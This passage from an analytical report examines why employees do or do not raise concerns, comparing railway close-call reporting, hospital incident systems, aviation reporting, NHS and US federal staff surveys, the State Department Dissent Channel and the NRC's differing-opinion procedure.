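The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) grew from three railways in 2014 to 25 in 2024. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found that NASA took 30 to 90 days to pass a report to the railway. NASA holds every report for at least 30 days so that managers can't easily connect it with a recent incident and guess who wrote it. The report then waits for the review team's next meeting. The hold reduces staff's fear of being identified, but it also lengthens the silence that makes reporting seem futile.

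NASA now warns railways about urgent hazards within about five days. Multer and colleagues suggest that NASA consider shortening the 30-day hold, and that the FRA explore the ASAP model, in which reports go straight to the employer. Sending reports directly would be faster, but it would only work where employees trust the railway with their names. At the smallest railways, managers can often guess who filed a report even without a name, so the FRA is testing review teams made up of outsiders.

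Review teams can also come to feel that their work is futile. They often lack the authority to make a fix and must persuade senior managers, who want cost and risk estimates that the teams have neither the time nor the skills to produce. At Site 3 in the earlier evaluation, managers rejected some recommendations without explaining why, which discouraged the team. An organisation that puts a committee between reporters and decision-makers therefore has to give feedback twice, first from the decision-makers to the committee and then from the committee to the reporters.

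Even when a railway acts, the result can be hard to see. Multer and colleagues sorted 232 corrective actions into types. About 44 percent were administrative, such as changes to procedures or training, and 27 percent were signs, job aids, communications and similar measures. Only about 16 percent were engineering changes. A driver who reports a badly lit switch and later notices a new memo may reasonably conclude that nothing happened. Most of the railways studied tracked their corrective actions only informally, so they would have had difficulty showing her what they had done.

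C3RS reports fell by 64 percent from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic cut rail services. By May 2024 they had not returned to their 2018 peak, even though more railways had joined. ASRS reports fell by 39 percent in 2020, but by 2023 they were almost back to their 2019 level. Multer and colleagues attribute C3RS's failure to recover to layoffs and retirements, which removed people who knew how it worked. That is plausible, and it means a reporting channel can decay simply because nobody tells new staff about it.

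Past experience can put staff off a new reporting channel before they have used it. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three terminals of a large freight railway, originally planned to last 12 months. Employees did not trust it, and many reports lacked detail. The evaluators suspect that the trial's length contributed, because the railway had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year. They advise other railways to run trials long enough for staff to see colleagues report without punishment and to see improvements follow.

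### Hospitals

A nurse or doctor in a typical hospital reports an incident to her own employer. Her report goes to managers or a safety department. They may know who she is, and they have to fit any investigation around their other work.

Hospitals had definitely captured only 94 of the 266 harm events in *Adverse Events*, a 2025 study by the HHS Office of Inspector General. They investigated few of the events they captured, and even fewer led to safety improvements. This suggests that nurses who expect their reports to change nothing are usually right.

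But she may have had a different reason for not reporting. According to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, staff did not consider the event to be harm in 46 percent of cases. Staff in the inspector general's 2012 study were probably also confused about which errors to report, according to a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality. They had not voluntarily reported any of the study's "never events", errors so serious that they should never happen. If futility were the main problem, staff should have dropped minor reports first and kept sending the serious ones, so the missing never events fit fear or confusion better.

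Staff surveys are stronger evidence that futility matters. In *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting*, Evans and colleagues (2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia. The most common barrier was lack of feedback, which 58 percent of doctors and 62 percent of nurses agreed put them off reporting. Yet 89 percent of the nurses had filed a report at some point, compared with 64 percent of the doctors. Lack of feedback can't explain this gap, since slightly more nurses than doctors cited it. Habit, training and ideas about whose job it is to fill in forms are more likely causes.

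A later review by Archer and colleagues (2017) found that fear of adverse consequences was the barrier to reporting that studies mentioned most often. This reflects what researchers asked and what staff told them, which may differ from what stops staff from reporting. Staff may also find it easier to blame missing feedback than to admit that they forgot or didn't want to look careless.

### Kinds of feedback

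"Feedback" can mean anything from an automatic receipt to a rebuilt railway junction. Benn and colleagues (2009) distinguish five kinds in *Feedback from Incident Reporting*. The examples below come from the aviation and railway systems.

| Kind of feedback | Example | What the reporter can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the report | NASA returns the strip with the reporter's name | The report arrived |
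| Responding quickly to a hazard | NASA warns a railway within about five days | Somebody read it and took it seriously, if she hears about the warning |
| Sharing lessons with everyone | CALLBACK prints excerpts from reports | Somebody reads reports like hers |
| Telling staff what the organisation did | A railway newsletter lists recent fixes | Reports lead to action |
| Improving the workplace | A railway installs better lighting at a switch | This problem has gone, though perhaps not because of her |

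A receipt does not raise p, the reporter's estimate of the chance that someone will act, and may even annoy her if nothing follows. A list of fixes can raise p for everyone who reads it. For example, the Federal Railroad Administration's *C3RS Corrective Actions / Risk Mitigation Interventions* (2024) lists, for the whole industry, changes that railways made because of C3RS reports.

None of the five fits a concern that the recipient considered and rejected. Incident reporting systems mostly don't need to cover this case, because a fault such as a damaged switch is obvious, but it may be the most common outcome for professional disagreements.

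### Studies that added feedback

Evans and colleagues followed their survey with a controlled trial, *Evaluation of an Intervention Aimed at Improving Voluntary Incident Reporting in Hospitals* (2007). Ten hospital units in South Australia received training, easier ways to report, better handling of reports and more feedback, while ten others carried on as before. Reporting rose by about 60 reports per 10,000 patient-days on the wards, relative to the comparison units, and by about 40 per 10,000 visits in emergency departments.

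This is good evidence that a hospital can raise reporting, but weak evidence that feedback caused the increase. A shorter form and a training session could have had the same effect. The units also weren't assigned at random, so those that got the package may have been more ready to improve.

Metro-North, a commuter railway serving New York, made similar changes to C3RS. Its C3RS manager told Multer and colleagues that for a long time "people really never saw anything coming out of C3RS". The railway gave every employee access to a dashboard of anonymised reports. Managers toured workplaces to answer questions, and the review team began interviewing reporters confidentially when it already knew who was involved. Over the following 12 months, reports exceeded their pre-pandemic level, and more people answered NASA's follow-up calls.

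Metro-North had no comparison group and changed several things at once while passengers were returning to the trains. Its increase in reports is still notable, because C3RS as a whole had not recovered. But a simple reminder might have had much the same effect. NASA and the review teams say that reporting also rises when a railway just reintroduces C3RS to its staff, even without results to show them.

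A hospital could test feedback alone quite cheaply by leaving the form and training unchanged, choosing half of its wards at random, and telling staff on those wards each month what came of their reports. The researchers should measure how many people report again and how much detail they give, because Site 4 shows that staff can file many reports that are poor. Until someone does this, the Kampala lottery remains the cleaner test of responsiveness.

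### Other reasons the systems differ

Feedback is only one of many differences between these systems.

| | ASRS | ASAP | C3RS | Typical hospital system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | NASA | The employer's review committee | NASA, then a review team at the railway | The hospital |
| Who sees the name | NASA, until it removes it | Usually the company | NASA, and a manager for some events | Often managers |
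| Protection for the reporter | No fine or suspension for most unintended violations | Protection under an agreement with the FAA | No discipline for events the agreement covers | Depends on the hospital |
| Usual feedback | Proof of filing and a public bulletin | Depends on the company | Proof of filing and sometimes a newsletter | Often none |
| Who can fix the problem | Airports, airlines and the FAA | The company, for its own operations | The railway | The hospital |

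Protection from punishment is probably the largest confound. ASRS and C3RS both offer it, and both receive many reports from people who have just broken a rule. At three C3RS sites, 44 percent of reports concerned events that the reporter had also disclosed to the railway, but the railways would not otherwise have known about the events in the other 56 percent. So protection also brings in new information, as long as reporters have some reason to include it.

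A legal duty to report does not seem to be enough by itself to produce reports. Of the 94 harm events that hospitals had captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to outside authorities. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported only five of those 15. The sample is tiny, and the duty fell on hospitals rather than individual nurses.

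Professional culture and the ease of filing also affect reporting. A pilot can often describe a mistake in terms of altitude and time, whereas a nurse may have to decide whether a very ill patient's decline was harm at all. Pilots also share the consequences of a crash with their passengers, so their V is unusually high. These differences would remain if a hospital copied CALLBACK.

The C3RS sites offer a better comparison because they had the same basic rules, the same formal protections and similar staff. The site that acted least on reports also disciplined reporters, and it lost their goodwill. This supports the idea that responsiveness matters, but it doesn't show how much of the loss came from inaction and how much from fear of discipline.

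### The volume problem

A reporting system can fail because it attracts too many reports. Macrae (2016), in *The Problem with Incident Reporting*, argues that healthcare has put too much effort into collecting reports and too little into investigating and learning from them. On this view, a hospital should not urge staff to report everything unless it also has people to deal with the reports.

Suppose staff would file 400 reports a month if they expected an answer to every one, and proportionally fewer as the share answered falls. If the recipient can answer K reports a month, and staff adjust gradually to the share they see him answer, the number of reports N settles where

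N = 400 × K/N

If he can answer 100 reports, N settles at 200 and he answers half of them. Another 200 reports never arrive because people have given up on filing them. If his employer doubles his capacity, some of those people start reporting again, so N rises to 283 and he still answers only 71 percent. He would need four times his original capacity to answer everyone. A manager who looked only at the original backlog would have budgeted for twice the capacity, and might decide that the extra money had been wasted.

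Site 1's railway review team received more reports than it had time to review, and Site 2's had a backlog of 200 cases after the trial. Both teams had started by analysing each report individually with every member present, partly to show the workforce that they took every concern seriously, but this contributed to delays.

NASA coped by giving most reports less attention. In an older InvestigateWest article, the director of ASRS said its funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept breaking records. About ten part-time experts read every report within three days but fully processed only 20 percent. People kept filing reports, probably because they got their proof of filing either way. A company that offers its staff no comparable benefit can't count on them to keep reporting.

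An organization can, however, reply to every report without investigating every one. Suppose a full investigation takes an hour, a short, specific reply takes three minutes, and the person handling reports has 100 hours a month for 400 reports. He could investigate 100 and ignore the other 300, or he could reply to all 400 in 20 hours and investigate 80. The second option means a fifth fewer investigations, but everyone who files a report knows it arrived.

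The reply has to contain something true and specific, such as "we have 30 reports about this switch and will decide on lighting in March". Grouping reports makes this easier, since a team can answer 30 people with one decision, and some railway review teams learned to work that way. Expert objections are harder to group because two researchers may distrust the same safety test for different reasons, and someone has to read both arguments before answering either.

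## What employee surveys show about silence, and about surveys themselves

Incident systems record only the people who reported. To find out why the others kept quiet, organisations usually survey them. A survey is also a reporting channel, and staff can stop answering it, or answer less honestly, when nothing seems to change as a result.

### Fear or futility

The best-known figures come from *Debunking Four Myths About Employee Silence* (2010), a Harvard Business Review article by Detert, Burris and Harrison. According to BusinessDay's reprint, the article used answers from 439 full-time workers in the Cornell National Social Survey who were not self-employed. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes its findings that some 26 percent had withheld problems or ideas for improvement because speaking up seemed futile, and 20 percent because they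 feared the consequences for themselves.

Roughly 114 people cited futility and 88 cited fear, and some probably cited both. If nobody cited both, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time even if the two reasons were equally common. The more people cited both, the stronger the evidence that futility is the more common reason, but its lead is still modest.

The question also covered ideas for improvement, which few people are afraid to suggest. When the same researchers asked staff at a large multinational only about ideas they had withheld from their direct supervisors, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear, compared with 1.3 times in the Cornell survey. The ratio might be lower still, or reversed, for a question about risks alone.

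US federal surveys come closer to risk reporting because they ask about wrongdoing. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service, has run them since 1980. Its *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) compares the 1980 and 1983 surveys, which asked employees whether they knew of fraud, waste or abuse in their agencies and whether they could report it without reprisal. Its *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) also covers what happened to those who reported.

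A third report, the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), used surveys from 1992 and 2010. It found that employees cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves. This is stronger evidence than the Cornell figures that a sense of futility keeps staff silent, because employees should be most afraid when their report accuses somebody.

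It still reflects what employees think would sway them, and most people would rather be seen to care about results than about protecting themselves. The official summary, GPO's *Blowing the Whistle*, also combines two beliefs when it says employees are more likely to tell management about a problem if they believe that management wants to know and will deal with it. A manager who wants to know is less likely to punish the person who reports the problem, so the first belief is partly about fear of punishment.

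Federal employees had good reason to be afraid, too. The Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel Commends MSPB Study on Whistleblowing* (2011) notes that about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals.

### Feeling safe and expecting action in the NHS

England's health service has the largest body of data. Most NHS organisations have a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, a member of staff whom colleagues can approach with concerns. The National Guardian's Office, which supported these guardians, analysed the annual staff survey in *Fear and Futility* (2023). The report found that in the best-scoring organisations, one respondent in five did not feel safe to speak up, and in others the figure was as high as one in two. It attributed this to both fear of bad consequences and the feeling that nothing changes, but did not say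 how much each contributed.

In the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian Survey 2023* (2023), 66 percent of guardians said the belief that nothing will be done stopped workers in their organisation from speaking up, compared with 58 percent in 2021. That put futility about level with fear of detriment as the main barrier. But these are guardians' opinions about other people, and guardians mostly hear from workers who did decide to speak.

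One guardian said that concerns about staffing feel futile because the staff to fix the problem don't exist. The people receiving these concerns may have read and agreed with every report and still been unable to act. A survey item about whether "anything will be done" can't distinguish this from neglect. An explanation would help a good deal when the recipient is unable to act, but very little when reports are neglected.

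The newest results come from the autumn 2025 NHS Staff Survey, which had over 760,000 respondents according to its *National Results*. Staff answered separate questions about whether they feel safe to speak up and whether they are confident their organisation would address the concern. Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published* gives the figures for concerns of any kind, and the charity Patient Safety Learning gives those for concerns about unsafe clinical practice.

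| Type of concern | Feel safe or secure raising it | Confident it would be addressed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that concerns them, 2024 | 61.8% | 49.5% | 12.3 points |
| Anything that concerns them, 2025 | 60.3% | 47.6% | 12.7 points |
| Unsafe clinical practice, 2025 | 71.1% | 55.5% | 15.6 points |

Fewer staff are confident that speaking up will lead to action than that it is safe. This doesn't mean that futility keeps more of them silent than fear does. The item about action is harder to agree with, because action depends on money, staffing and senior managers as well as goodwill. Neither item measures whether respondents have withheld anything, and anyone who neither agreed nor disagreed counts as not confident.

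The people who matter most here are those who feel safe but expect no action, because protecting them from retaliation will not persuade them to report. The 2025 totals imply that they make up at least 12.7 percent of respondents. The share could in principle be as high as 52 percent, because the totals don't show how many of the people who feel safe also expect action. Anyone with the individual answers could calculate the true figure in minutes, and it would be more useful than either total.

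Staff feel safer raising clinical concerns than concerns in general, and are more confident that something will be done about them. This may be because they can point to agreed standards for clinical practice. If so, staff who want to question a judgement or a policy will feel less safe doing so and less confident that it will lead to action.

### Why correlations point to fear

Surveys can also examine why people speak up or stay silent without asking them for a reason. Researchers measure how much people speak up, how much they withhold and what they believe, then check which answers correlate. Using this method, Sherf and colleagues linked speaking up mainly to perceived impact, and silence mainly to feeling unsafe. They explain the difference with two motivational systems from psychology, one that moves people toward rewards and one that holds them back from threats.

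This looks like a contradiction. People who withhold something mostly blame futility, yet the amount they withhold depends more on fear.

Both can be true. Imagine 100 employees who all doubt that reports lead anywhere, half of whom are also afraid of their boss. Each fearful employee withholds four concerns a year, and each of the others withholds two. When asked why in a survey, all 100 can truthfully say that speaking up is futile. But a researcher who looks for correlations will find that only fear is linked to withholding concerns, because everyone has the same sense of futility, so it can't explain why some employees withhold more than others.

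Real workplaces are less uniform, so this can be only part of the answer. Another part may be how people describe their own behaviour. An employee who thinks suggestions are pointless may stop making them without ever feeling that she is holding anything back. On a questionnaire, she would score low on voice without scoring high on silence. By contrast, an employee who stays quiet in a meeting because her director is there knows that she is withholding something.

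If Sherf and colleagues are right, an organisation that starts responding to reports should expect more of them, but not necessarily the ones staff are afraid to write. Their panel study also tested whether speaking up or staying silent affected what people believed, which makes the result firmer than a single survey could. But it was not an experiment, so people who answered differently may have differed in other ways.

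### Reasons are not causes

A respondent who ticks "nothing would be done" gives a reason she had in mind, but she doesn't reveal what would have changed her decision. Suppose that V = 10, c = 1 and f = 2 in the earlier decision rule, and that she puts the chance of action at 0.2. She then expects a benefit of 2 from reporting, which is less than c + f = 3, so she keeps quiet. Futility is a true answer to the question, but she would report if either the chance of action rose to 0.3 or her fear went away.

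To get closer to the cause, the survey could instead ask people who withheld a concern whether they would have raised it if they had been certain nobody would retaliate, and then whether they would have raised it if they had been certain somebody would act. Answers about imagined situations are also unreliable, but they at least concern the remedies the organisation has to choose between.

Respondents also find it easier to say "nothing would have happened", which blames management, than to admit "I was afraid". A worried employee may also doubt that the survey is anonymous and hide her fear from her employer. Both tendencies would make fear look rarer than it is, so correcting for them could erase a modest lead of futility over fear as a reason for silence, such as the one in the Cornell survey.

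### One mood behind many answers

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of NHS staff who felt safe to speak up fell by 1.5 points, the share confident that action would follow fell by 1.9 points, and the share who felt involved in decisions about changes at work fell by 1.5 points. The survey has too many respondents for these falls to be chance. But because all three fell by similar amounts, a drop in general morale is a simpler explanation than three separate changes in belief. People who are fed up with their employer may give lower ratings on every question, including questions they have never thought about.

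Exhaustion might be part of that mood. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 people, found that those who were more burnt out also withheld more and spoke up less, with a correlation of 0.36, or about 13 percent of the variation. Burnt-out staff may lack the energy to report, staying silent may wear people down, or tired people may give gloomier answers to every question.

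Mood can't explain everything, because answers to different questions sometimes move in opposite directions. The National Guardian's Office's *Analysis of the 2023 NHS Staff Survey* (2024) found signs that general confidence in speaking up was improving, while the share of staff who felt secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice was at a five-year low. Among medical professionals, that share fell from 75.1 percent in 2021 to 69.4 percent in 2023. Presumably, something specific to clinical concerns had changed.

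Small changes in survey scores get more attention than they deserve. When the overall speaking-up score went from 6.46 to 6.45, the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) warned of a possible slide into disengagement and silence, and called for a stronger role for guardians. The office had an interest in that conclusion, and a drop of 0.01 is too small to support the warning or any reading other than that little changed.

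### The people who do not answer

Staff who have given up on being heard have little reason to fill in a survey about speaking up. If they don't respond, the results will understate how many staff feel this way.

*Organizational Survey Response* (Spitzmüller and Glenn, 2006) reviews several ways researchers can study people who don't respond to surveys. They can compare respondents with everyone else using personnel records, though these contain little about attitudes. They can treat people who answer late as a stand-in for people who never answer. They can follow up with non-respondents, but this reaches only the more willing ones. Or they can use "population profiling", in which they survey nearly everyone's attitudes first and then see who ignores a later survey.

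In *Employee attitude surveys*, Rogelberg, Luong and colleagues studied 194 employees from a wide variety of organisations. Those who would refuse a survey request were less satisfied with their jobs and supervisors, less committed, and more likely to intend to quit than those who would comply. They also thought worse of how their organisation handled survey data. The futility explanation predicts this pattern, but general dissatisfaction could equally have caused both the refusal and the low opinion of how the data was handled.

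How much this distorts the results depends on how many people refuse on purpose. Rogelberg, Conway and colleagues (2003), in *Profiling active and passive nonrespondents to an organizational survey*, used population profiling with 405 people and found that deliberate refusers were a small group, less satisfied than respondents with the body running the survey. Most non-respondents had forgotten the survey or not got round to it, and their attitudes were much like respondents' attitudes.

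Thompson and Surface (2007), in *Employee Surveys Administered Online*, found something similar among military and civilian workers. Those who completed an online survey about their workplace held much the same views overall as those who didn't, some of whom had been put off by the online format. So a low response rate doesn't prove that staff are disillusioned, and it doesn't necessarily distort the average for job satisfaction.

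A few people who refuse to answer a survey hardly change its average on pay or workload, but they could still ruin its result on futility, because they are exactly the people who think the survey is useless. If two members of a 20-person safety team have given up on being heard, the survey may measure morale accurately from the other 18 and still miss the two warnings that mattered.

### Whether the results will be used

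The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, used to ask federal staff directly about futility. Its annual Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) asked whether they believed the answers "will be used to make my agency a better place to work".

In the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Results*, 55 percent of respondents agreed that the agency would use their answers, 23 percent were neutral and 22 percent disagreed. Yet 73 percent would recommend the agency as a good place to work, so many people who liked it did not agree that it would use their answers. Agreement was lower among staff at the Office of Personnel Management, at 43.5 percent, down two points from the year before, according to its *2018 Employee Survey Results*.

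These figures cover only the people who answered. If 40 percent of an agency's staff respond and 45 percent of those agree, then 18 percent of all staff are known to believe in the survey, and the true figure could be anything from 18 to 78 percent. OPM weights the answers to match the workforce by agency and demographic group, but personnel files don't record who has become disillusioned, so weighting can't correct the results if those people respond less often.

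The score can improve even as trust in the survey falls. For example, an agency might have 100 people, of whom 40 believe the results will be used and 60 do not.

| | Believers who respond | Doubters who respond | Response rate | Respondents who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 24 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 42% | 57% |
| Later year | 24 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 33% | 73% |

The agency's leaders would see the score jump by 16 points even though nobody has changed their mind between the two years, because half of the doubters who used to respond have stopped responding. A rising score on this item is good news only if the response rate has not fallen.

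The Partnership for Public Service (2026), a nonprofit that used federal survey data to rank agencies for over 20 years, found that agencies with higher scores on this item also had higher response rates. It concluded that people were more motivated to take the survey when they felt their leaders responded to feedback. If employees who doubted this stopped answering, their agency's score would rise while its response rate fell. That would weaken the pattern, so the real link may be stronger than it looks. But good management could also explain the pattern, since a well-run agency may both act on results and send better reminders. Because the comparison is between agencies, it also doesn't show that the individuals who lost faith were the ones who stopped answering.

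According to OPM, government-wide response rates ranged from 41 to 52 percent between 2010 and 2019, and from 34 to 44 percent between 2020 and 2024. Rates may have fallen because staff came to see responding as futile, but the decline could also have other causes. Response rates have fallen for surveys of almost every kind, and the pandemic changed how federal staff worked. Testing the futility explanation would require average scores on the item about results for the same years.

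### What organisations do after a survey

If inaction drives people away, the period after a survey should matter more than the questionnaire. Huebner and Zacher (2021), in *Following Up on Employee Surveys*, reviewed the research on that period, when managers are supposed to share the results with staff, plan changes and carry them out. They found that organisations often neglect this work and that researchers have neglected it too. Their advice includes enabling managers to do it, which is sensible because a team's results often go to a line manager who has no budget and doesn't know how to interpret them.

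The review lacks the comparison needed to answer this question. An employer would have to act on the survey results in some randomly chosen teams but not in others, then compare who answers the next survey and how frankly. The survey of garment workers in India didn't go that far.

Without such a study, people rely on a popular claim that staff tire of inaction, not of surveys. It comes largely from consultancies and software firms that sell surveys, and they benefit from it because it implies that a client with a falling response rate needn't buy fewer surveys and may also need to buy help with action plans. The claim may well be right, and these vendors have more data than anyone else. But their clients are not a random sample, and a client that acts on its results probably differs in other ways from one that doesn't.

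OPM's experience with its own staff suggests that frequent surveys don't have to wear people out. OPM's *Time for a Check-up* reports that the response rate to a quarterly survey began at 36 percent, later reached 66 percent and then fell to 56 percent. The director wrote to staff about the results, which may have helped, but response rates at one agency could change over a few quarters for many reasons.

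### The end of the federal survey

OPM cancelled its 2025 survey that August. E&E News' *Trump cancels federal employee survey* reports that the agency wanted to remove questions added under President Biden and bring the survey back in 2026. The Partnership ran a substitute survey, open to every federal employee, in November and December. It produced an engagement score of 32 out of 100.

FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data* quotes OPM's director, Scott Kupor, dismissing the survey because 11,000 responses from a workforce of two million was a rate of 0.5 percent. He was right to be wary, but because the respondents chose themselves, not because there were too few of them. A random sample of 11,000 would be accurate to within about one percentage point. In this survey, someone angry about layoffs had more reason to take part than a contented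 colleague. The most unhappy staff were probably over-represented, the reverse of the usual bias, because the survey came from outside and they thought somebody might listen.

The government-wide survey did not return. In July 2026, Kupor told agencies to run their own surveys (*Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements*, 2026). The final rule followed in the autumn, and NJTODAY.NEWS's *Federal employee viewpoint survey ends as OPM tells agencies to run their* (2026) reports that every agency must conduct a survey by the end of the year.

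Each agency's survey must include the ten standard items listed in OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026), including one on whether employees can report a suspected breach of the law or the rules "without fear of reprisal". The list no longer includes the item about whether results will be used, so the federal government will keep measuring fear but no longer requires agencies to measure futility. An agency can put the question back, but Partnership for Public Service's *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* (2026) warns that the approval process for extra questions will probably deter most agencies.

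OPM's *Measure What Matters* argues for the change by calling it a disservice to ask employees to fill in surveys if the managers closest to the work don't review the results and use them to fix problems. On this view, a central survey is too far from the people who could act on it. OPM still wants to compare agencies, and Federal News Network's *OPM seeks to decentralize, revise governmentwide federal employee survey* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would require them to send OPM their results within 90 days.

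The Partnership replies that a neutral body used to hold the answers, and that leaders who run their own survey will find it easier to work out who said what. Some staff may then refuse to answer, and others may answer favourably out of fear. Much will depend on how far staff trust the recipient, as with railway reports that go straight to the employer. The first results should show what happens to participation, but not much about candour.

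### Participation and honesty

An organisation can't tell from a survey's response rate whether employees have become less honest. If they grow more afraid, they may respond at the same rate but give better scores, and the organisation will mistake this for improvement.

Participation and honesty can also conflict in the design of a survey. OPM's playbook says that an anonymous survey may increase candour, but it prevents the agency from sending reminders only to people who haven't answered and makes it harder to study who they are. Giving each employee a personal link lets the agency monitor participation closely, but it also gives staff a reason to be careful about what they write. The playbook also says that confusion over whether a survey is anonymous or confidential is one of the most common causes of low participation, though it cites no evidence for this.

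Asking people whether they answered a survey honestly doesn't work, because anyone who was dishonest has reason to hide it. A list experiment avoids this problem because nobody has to admit to answering dishonestly. The organisers randomly split respondents into two halves. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and says only how many are true. The other half does the same with those four plus "I gave more favourable answers in this survey than I really believe". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30 percent of staff gave answers more favourable than their real views.

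The method needs a lot of people. With 400 in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the 30 percent could be anywhere from 16 to 44. A survey the size of the NHS one could bring the margin below half a point. Even then, it would measure only the people who responded, and those who feel safe enough to admit dishonesty are probably not the most frightened staff.

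## Dissent procedures, accident inquiries and compulsory reports

Official records sometimes show how one warning passed from the person who raised it to the person who dropped it. A survey can't show that, though it can show how many staff expect no answer to their warnings.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In November 1970, more than 50 American diplomats signed a letter to the Secretary of State opposing the invasion of Cambodia. Someone leaked it, and President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that he fire the signers. The department kept them on, and three months later it gave staff a formal right to dissent. Berndt and Holzer describe what followed in *The State Department Dissent Channel*. The first instructions told dissenters to keep their views in-house but obliged nobody to act on them. The channel's likely users saw this futility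 problem almost at once. The Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected and asked for an office that would pass each dissent to senior officials and answer it. The department agreed in April 1972.

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) lets staff dissent by cable or memo without anyone's clearance, and an ambassador must send the message on promptly even if he disagrees with it. The Policy Planning Staff, who advise the Secretary of State, give copies to the Secretary and four other officials. The staff must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. Supervisors may not hold a dissent against its author in a performance review, and anyone who retaliates or reveals the author's name faces discipline.

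A reply can satisfy these rules and still contain very little information. In 1974 a diplomat in Honduras complained that visiting members of Congress were making illegal requests, such as to smuggle gemstones in the diplomatic pouch. According to History News Network's *Department of State’s Dissent Channel Revealed*, the department answered that its guidance on congressional travel was adequate, which gave the diplomat nothing to check or dispute.

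Use of the channel has risen and fallen with the administration. It peaked in 1977, under President Carter, at 28 to 33 messages, depending on who counted. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* reports only five in one of the first Reagan years, when many officers said they were afraid to use it. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) gives a low of two in 2000. After another year with only a handful of messages, The Foreign Service Journal (2005) raised the concern that constructive dissent was disappearing.

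The channel stayed in use. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, or almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017. If more than 250 of them arrived in the first three decades, up to 150 arrived in the next 16 years, which is about the same rate. 1977 was an exceptional year, so comparing it only with 2005 wrongly suggests that the channel was dying out.

Counting messages also doesn't show a large change in how diplomats use the channel. Fifty-one diplomats signed a dissent on Syria in 2016, and nearly 1,000 signed one against President Trump's travel ban in 2017. The channel had received fewer than half that many messages in its whole history. Messages with so many authors rarely stay secret, and these two leaked. The signers may have wanted colleagues and the public to know where they stood, whatever the Secretary decided.

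They had little reason to expect him to change course. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) examined the few messages that had become public and concluded that dissents may rarely affect policy. Those on East Pakistan in 1971, Iraq, Syria and the travel ban apparently changed nothing. After the East Pakistan message, the Nixon administration pressed for the reassignment of Archer Blood, the consul general who had sent it. The one apparent success was a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some people credit with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement.

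Berndt and Holzer say that dissents have shifted timelines, prompted policy reviews and influenced how leaders thought about a problem years later. Holzer used to oversee the channel, and the article gives no count of such cases. But the public messages are also a poor sample, because they mostly concern wars and presidential decisions, which no memo was likely to reverse. A dissent that quietly changed a visa procedure would not have reached the newspapers.

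The latest large dissent was a cable to Secretary of State Marco Rubio protesting the closure of USAID, the American aid agency. *Hundreds of US diplomats join letter to Rubio to protest dismantling* (Pamuk, March 2025) reported that more than 700 people had signed it. AFSA, the diplomats' union, gave the group a prize and explained why in *William R. Rivkin Award for Constructive Dissent by a Mid-Level Officer* (2025). There, one author says he is proud of the cable, "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been", and another says Rubio publicly denied that it existed. AFSA says the cable prompted congressional inquiries, but the government dismantled USAID anyway.

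A signer told Murphy (2025), in *AFSA Honors RIFed AID Staff for Constructive Dissent*, that signing was "terrifying" because he expected to lose his job. He did lose it, but so did many of his colleagues at USAID, so his dismissal doesn't show retaliation. Other staff may still have learned from it that dissent is risky, much as they would have from retaliation.

Staff may also be becoming less aware of the channel. Raw Story's *US diplomacy faces 'crisis' as morale plummets under Trump*, summarising a December 2025 New York Times report, says that orientation for new staff no longer mentions it. The union's president wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that dissent is unwelcome and can lead to retribution. In Axios' *Dangerously low* (2025), the department said that Rubio values candid insights. The union is in open conflict with the administration, so its president is not neutral,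 but the change to orientation could reduce reporting even if he is wrong. The railways' confidential system seems to have received fewer reports for the same reason, after experienced staff retired and nobody told their replacements about it.

### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions (DPOs) also began after some staff went public with technical concerns. It dates from about 1976, according to historical extracts published by the NRC, and was apparently a response to those concerns. Its designers separated the job of examining a dissent from the job of defending the policy, whereas the State Department leaves both to one office.

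| | Dissent Channel | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can challenge | Foreign policy | A technical, legal or policy position the agency has already adopted |
| Who examines it | The Secretary's policy advisers | A panel of experts with no part in the issue |
| Who replies | The same advisers | A senior official, who must give reasons |
| Target time | 30 to 60 working days | 135 working days |
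| Appeal | None | To the agency's top staff official or the Commission, with a target of 77 more working days |

The NRC's current rules also give the dissenter a say in setting up the panel and regular updates on its progress. If the decision leads to further work, the official in charge must tell the dissenter about any delay and the reason for it. On paper, dissenters get more complete feedback than people who use any of the incident reporting systems in aviation, railways or hospitals.

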